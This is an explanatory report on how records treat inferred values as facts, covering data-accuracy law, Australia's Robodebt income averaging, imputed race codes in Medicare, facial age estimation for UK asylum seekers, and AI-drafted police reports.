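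| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 7 | Police and other criminal justice authorities in the EU | Distinguish facts from personal assessments "as far as possible" | Demand a correction under Article 16 |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | US federal agencies | Keep records used in decisions accurate and complete enough to be fair to the person | Request an amendment and, if the agency refuses, file a statement of disagreement |

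Article 7 comes closest to requiring a flag. It was written with human judgments in mind, such as a detective's view that a witness is unreliable, but a risk score is not a fact either. The article also requires a police force that sends data to another to add, as far as possible, what the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete and up to date the data are.

The most specific advice comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under its *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), records should show that an AI system's outputs are "statistically informed guesses rather than facts", where the data came from, and which AI system produced the inference. If an organisation later finds that the input was wrong, or that a flaw in the system may have affected the result, it should record that too. The ICO put this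 guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on June 19, 2025, so the wording may change.

The ICO distinguishes statistical accuracy, which is how often a system gets the right answer, from the legal accuracy principle, which is about whether the record misleads. A system can comply with the legal principle without being right every time. The entry "software estimate: 19" can therefore be legally accurate even if the person is 16, because the software did produce 19. The ICO limits this loophole by also requiring, for fairness, that the system be accurate enough for its purpose.

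According to the ICO, someone affected by a wrong inference may also ask the organisation to add information countering it, so that later users of the record see both. Under the Privacy Act, this right has more force because the agency must mark the disputed part of the record once a person has filed a statement of disagreement, and must include the statement whenever it shares that part.

A person can use either right only if they know the inference exists. The Privacy Act covers only US citizens and permanent residents, which excludes most asylum seekers. A counter-statement is free text, so it has no effect if software makes the decision and reads only the disputed value.

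### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software that treated estimates of people's earnings as fact. Australia pays unemployment benefit every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office held mainly yearly totals from employers. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared those totals with the earnings that people had declared to the benefits agency. If the tax figure was higher, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for years long past. When people didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the system divided the yearly pay equally across fortnights and used the result as their actual earnings.

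Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. Three people each earn A$26,000 in a year, and each receives the full benefit for 13 of the 26 fortnights. Averaging their annual earnings gives each of them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would cut the benefit by A$450 a fortnight and create a debt of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights.

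| When the person earned the money | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the fortnights without benefit | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Evenly through the year, without declaring it | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Only in the fortnights on benefit, without declaring it | A$7,150 | A$5,850 |

The equal split is a model that assumes steady pay, so it is exact for the second person, whose pay was steady. The first person did nothing wrong and owes nothing. The assumption is especially poor for people on unemployment benefit, many of whom move in and out of work during the year.

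Staff could reasonably have used income averaging to choose which cases to review, but under Robodebt the government also used it to decide them. Deanna Amato sued after the government took her tax refund, and in November 2019 it conceded that averaged income could not establish her debt. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a first class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

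A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement*, 2025). It also found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Some people went hungry, and some took their own lives. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the next year's cabinet proposal left that out.

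The 2021 settlement SBS described did not take account of what the commission later uncovered. The claimants' law firm appealed in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay more a year later. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the sums:

- A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million that group members received in 2022 and the debts that the government had refunded or cancelled
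- A$13.5 million for the claimants' legal costs
- up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme

According to The New Daily (2026), about 125,000 people registered for a share, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The newspaper puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The law firm expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying in mid-2028 the people who chose an individual assessment. Some of them will have waited more than a decade since the first false debts.

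### Race and ethnicity in Medicare records

Medicare, the US health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, has a race code for each member. Most codes come from old applications for Social Security cards. Before 1980 applicants could choose only White, Black or Other, and the Social Security Administration stopped routinely collecting race information in 1989.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) fills some of the gaps in Medicare's race and ethnicity data with an algorithm from the Research Triangle Institute. The algorithm reclassifies people as Hispanic or Asian/Pacific Islander using names common in those groups, residence in Puerto Rico or Hawaii, and requests for material in Spanish. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Inaccuracies in Medicare's Race and Ethnicity Data* (2022) reports that the algorithm supplies the code for about two-thirds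 of the people Medicare lists as Hispanic and one-third of those it lists as Asian/Pacific Islander.

The inspectors compared the codes with what nursing home residents had reported about themselves, or what a caregiver had reported for them.

| Group | Listed in this group, but identify otherwise | Identify with this group, but not listed in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 28% | 13% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 17% | 24% |
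| American Indian/Alaska Native | 46% | 35% |

The algorithm isn't designed to identify American Indians or Alaska Natives, so it didn't cause the result in the last row. It raised the share of residents whom Medicare lists correctly by 55 percentage points among those who identify as Hispanic and by 18 points among those who identify as Asian/Pacific Islander.

*Harmonization of Self-Reported Race/Ethnicity to Enhance Health Equity Research Using Medicare Data* (Zafar, Jarrín and colleagues, 2023) later checked the codes for 1.7 million members who died in 2019. It found that the codes missed 13% of Hispanic members and 24% of Asian American and Pacific Islander members, just as the inspectors had. Its totals also imply that about 21% of those listed as Hispanic were listed wrongly, compared with the inspectors' 28%.

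A wrong race or ethnicity code matters for research and may lead health programs aimed at particular groups to reach the wrong people, though it doesn't cause anyone to lose coverage. The inspectors accept that imputation may suit estimates for whole populations but call it "problematic when predicting an individual's race and ethnicity".

The record doesn't distinguish reported values from inferred ones. CMS's documentation for the field, *Research Triangle Institute (RTI) Race Code*, defines code 5 as Hispanic, whether the person chose that category decades ago or the algorithm matched a surname. The word "derived" appears once, in the description of the whole field. A researcher who also has the original Social Security code can find the changed records by comparing the two, but someone who has only the newer field can't.

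CMS also has a newer method that gives each person a probability for every group instead of a single code. Suppose ten people each have a 70% chance of being Hispanic. Adding the probabilities gives seven Hispanic people, which is right on average, while assigning each person the most likely code gives ten. A probability is also hard to mistake for a fact, so readers can tell it is an estimate without a separate label.

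The best remedy is to ask people their race and ethnicity. The inspectors recommended that CMS collect its own self-reported data, and Murray, Cahn and colleagues note in *Race and Ethnicity Data Collection Practices and Challenges* that enrollment forms for private Medicare plans included optional questions on race and ethnicity by January 2023. In its *Advance Announcement of January 2026 Software Release*, CMS then removed the questions from the model form for applications dated January 1, 2026 or later. CMS will therefore have fewer answers it can use to replace or check its inferences.

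### Estimating the age of asylum seekers

In the UK, an inferred age can determine how the law treats a young person. Many asylum seekers arrive without documents, and some who say they are children look older. Under the current rule, officers treat a person as an adult without further inquiry only if two of them independently judge that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" the person is significantly over 18. They refer anyone else whose age is in doubt to a local authority as a child, and social workers there can assess them at length.

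People whom officers class as adults go into adult accommodation and may face detention. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) stresses that this first decision usually comes before they have seen a lawyer. They have no right of appeal and can challenge the decision only through judicial review, a court case about whether an authority acted lawfully.

Officers already make many mistakes when they judge age. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that officers first assessed 43% of people as adults in about 6,400 age cases in the year to March 2026. Of those they judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. An official inspection found a far higher rate, 22 children among 29 people judged to be adults, but it covered only cases that local authorities had gone on to decide, probably the most doubtful ones.

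The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, wants to give officers a second source of information. Facial age estimation software learns from photos of people whose ages are known, then estimates a person's age from a new photo. Officers are not yet using it, according to the ministry's guide *Facial age estimation* (May 2026). The ministry is testing the software this year and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027, a year later than a minister had suggested to Parliament in July 2025. Officers will treat its estimates as advice and make the decisions themselves.

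The guide puts the error of the best systems at around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. If that is the average size of the error, and the errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 3.1 years. The table shows what this would mean at different "challenge ages", the estimated ages at which the software classes somebody as an adult.

| Challenge age | 16-year-olds classed as adults | 22-year-olds classed as children |
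|---|---|---|
| 18 | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 83% |

No age threshold protects both children and adults from being misclassified. A shop that sells alcohol can set its threshold at 25 because an adult who is wrongly challenged only has to show a passport, which an asylum seeker without documents can't do.

Actual errors may be much larger. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* analysed US government test results for software from Cognitec, the German company that won the contract to supply the algorithm. With photos taken at the US border, the software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults. With better photos from immigration offices, it still did so for more than a third. It classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but fewer than a quarter of Eastern European ones. A higher challenge age lowers the error for every group but widens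 the relative gap between them. At a challenge age of 24, a West African 16-year-old was more than ten times as likely as an Eastern European one to pass for an adult.

The journalists also obtained an internal Home Office test of seven algorithms, dated April 2025. The best-performing algorithm, which may or may not be Cognitec's, estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was 4.6 years. People from that region were the largest group in age disputes in 2025. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing.

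The guide describes officers testing their judgment against the software's estimate. That check is also weaker than it seems, because both are based on the same face. According to the internal test, trauma and hard travel may make people look older. If so, the officer and the software can both overestimate a person's age, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

The Home Office guide does not cover how officers will record the estimate. An entry that reads only "adult" would not show whether software played any part. If officers recorded the estimated age, software version, challenge age and photo quality, a lawyer or social worker could judge the evidence later.

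An inferred age can end up recorded as the person's own statement. In the UK, officers can ask people who accept that they are adults to sign a "Statement of Age" form. If someone signs because an officer's or a computer's estimate seems certain, the form still looks like their own admission. After an inspection, the Home Office agreed to publish guidance on what signing means and how officials might use the form in later decisions.

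### Police reports drafted with AI

Some police forces use software that drafts reports from body camera audio. A mistake in the draft can become an official statement that a named person threatened somebody or resisted arrest. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record that generative AI wrote in whole or in part.

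California's SB 524 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder, it covers police reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but not every police use of AI. The reports must disclose the use of AI, and an officer must verify them. This duty to disclose remains after human review, whereas under the EU's AI Act human review removes it for published text.

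Police must also keep the first draft for as long as the final report and identify the recordings used to produce it, according to the California State Senate. These records are more useful than the disclaimer. The digital rights group EFF found that Draft One, a widely sold drafting tool, obscures which parts of a finished report came from the software. EFF points out that a judge or defense lawyer can compare a stored first draft with the final report to see what the officer changed.

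### Whether a label is enough

A label can't protect anyone if no person reads it. If the Robodebt system had stored each figure as "average of yearly pay", the entry would have been accurate, but the software would still have calculated the same debt from it.

There is little evidence that reading the label makes officials more careful. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. That counts against a common worry about "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgment. Human Rights Watch has raised this worry about age estimation.

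The result is less encouraging for labels, because participants knew that the advice came from an algorithm but were not noticeably more sceptical of it than of a person's advice. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a scandal over false fraud accusations against Dutch families had just made them wary. None of the experiments tested showing an error rate beside the prediction, which might work better than naming the source.

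Labels may also weaken the incentive to be accurate. When the ICO consulted on generative AI, a law firm warned that developers might put less effort into accuracy if disclaimers were enough to comply with the law. The ICO's summary, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, also reports that the regulator received little evidence on whether technical safeguards work in practice.

Confirming an inferred fact before using it is a stronger protection. Since 1988, US federal agencies that match their files against another body's records have generally had to verify a finding independently, notify the person and allow time to contest it before cutting their benefits. Under a rule like that, the mismatch with tax office records would have led to an inquiry, which would have found that the first person in the Robodebt example had no debt. Under Robodebt, the agency did ask people to explain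 the mismatch, but it treated silence or a lost payslip as agreement. It had the power to ask employers and should have done that checking itself.

Officials can confirm a person's race by asking one question, but they often can't confirm age. Where they can't confirm a value, they need a rule for who gets the benefit of the doubt, such as the UK's two-officer rule. Adding software helps only if its estimate can't be the reason officials classify a doubtful case as "adult".

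Storing estimates separately makes such rules easier to enforce. If the averaged earnings had gone into a field for estimates, and the debt formula had used only confirmed earnings, the system could not have issued a bill until someone found the real figures. However, every program that uses the records must handle both fields, and staff under pressure may copy a value from one to the other.

Expiry dates suit estimates of values that change or that better evidence will soon replace. They would be of little use for race or for income in a past year, but they would suit an estimated age. If an officer records a 15-year-old as 17, the file will list the person as an adult a year later, when the person is 16. If the estimate expired after a few weeks unless a social worker confirmed it, somebody would have to review the case before then.
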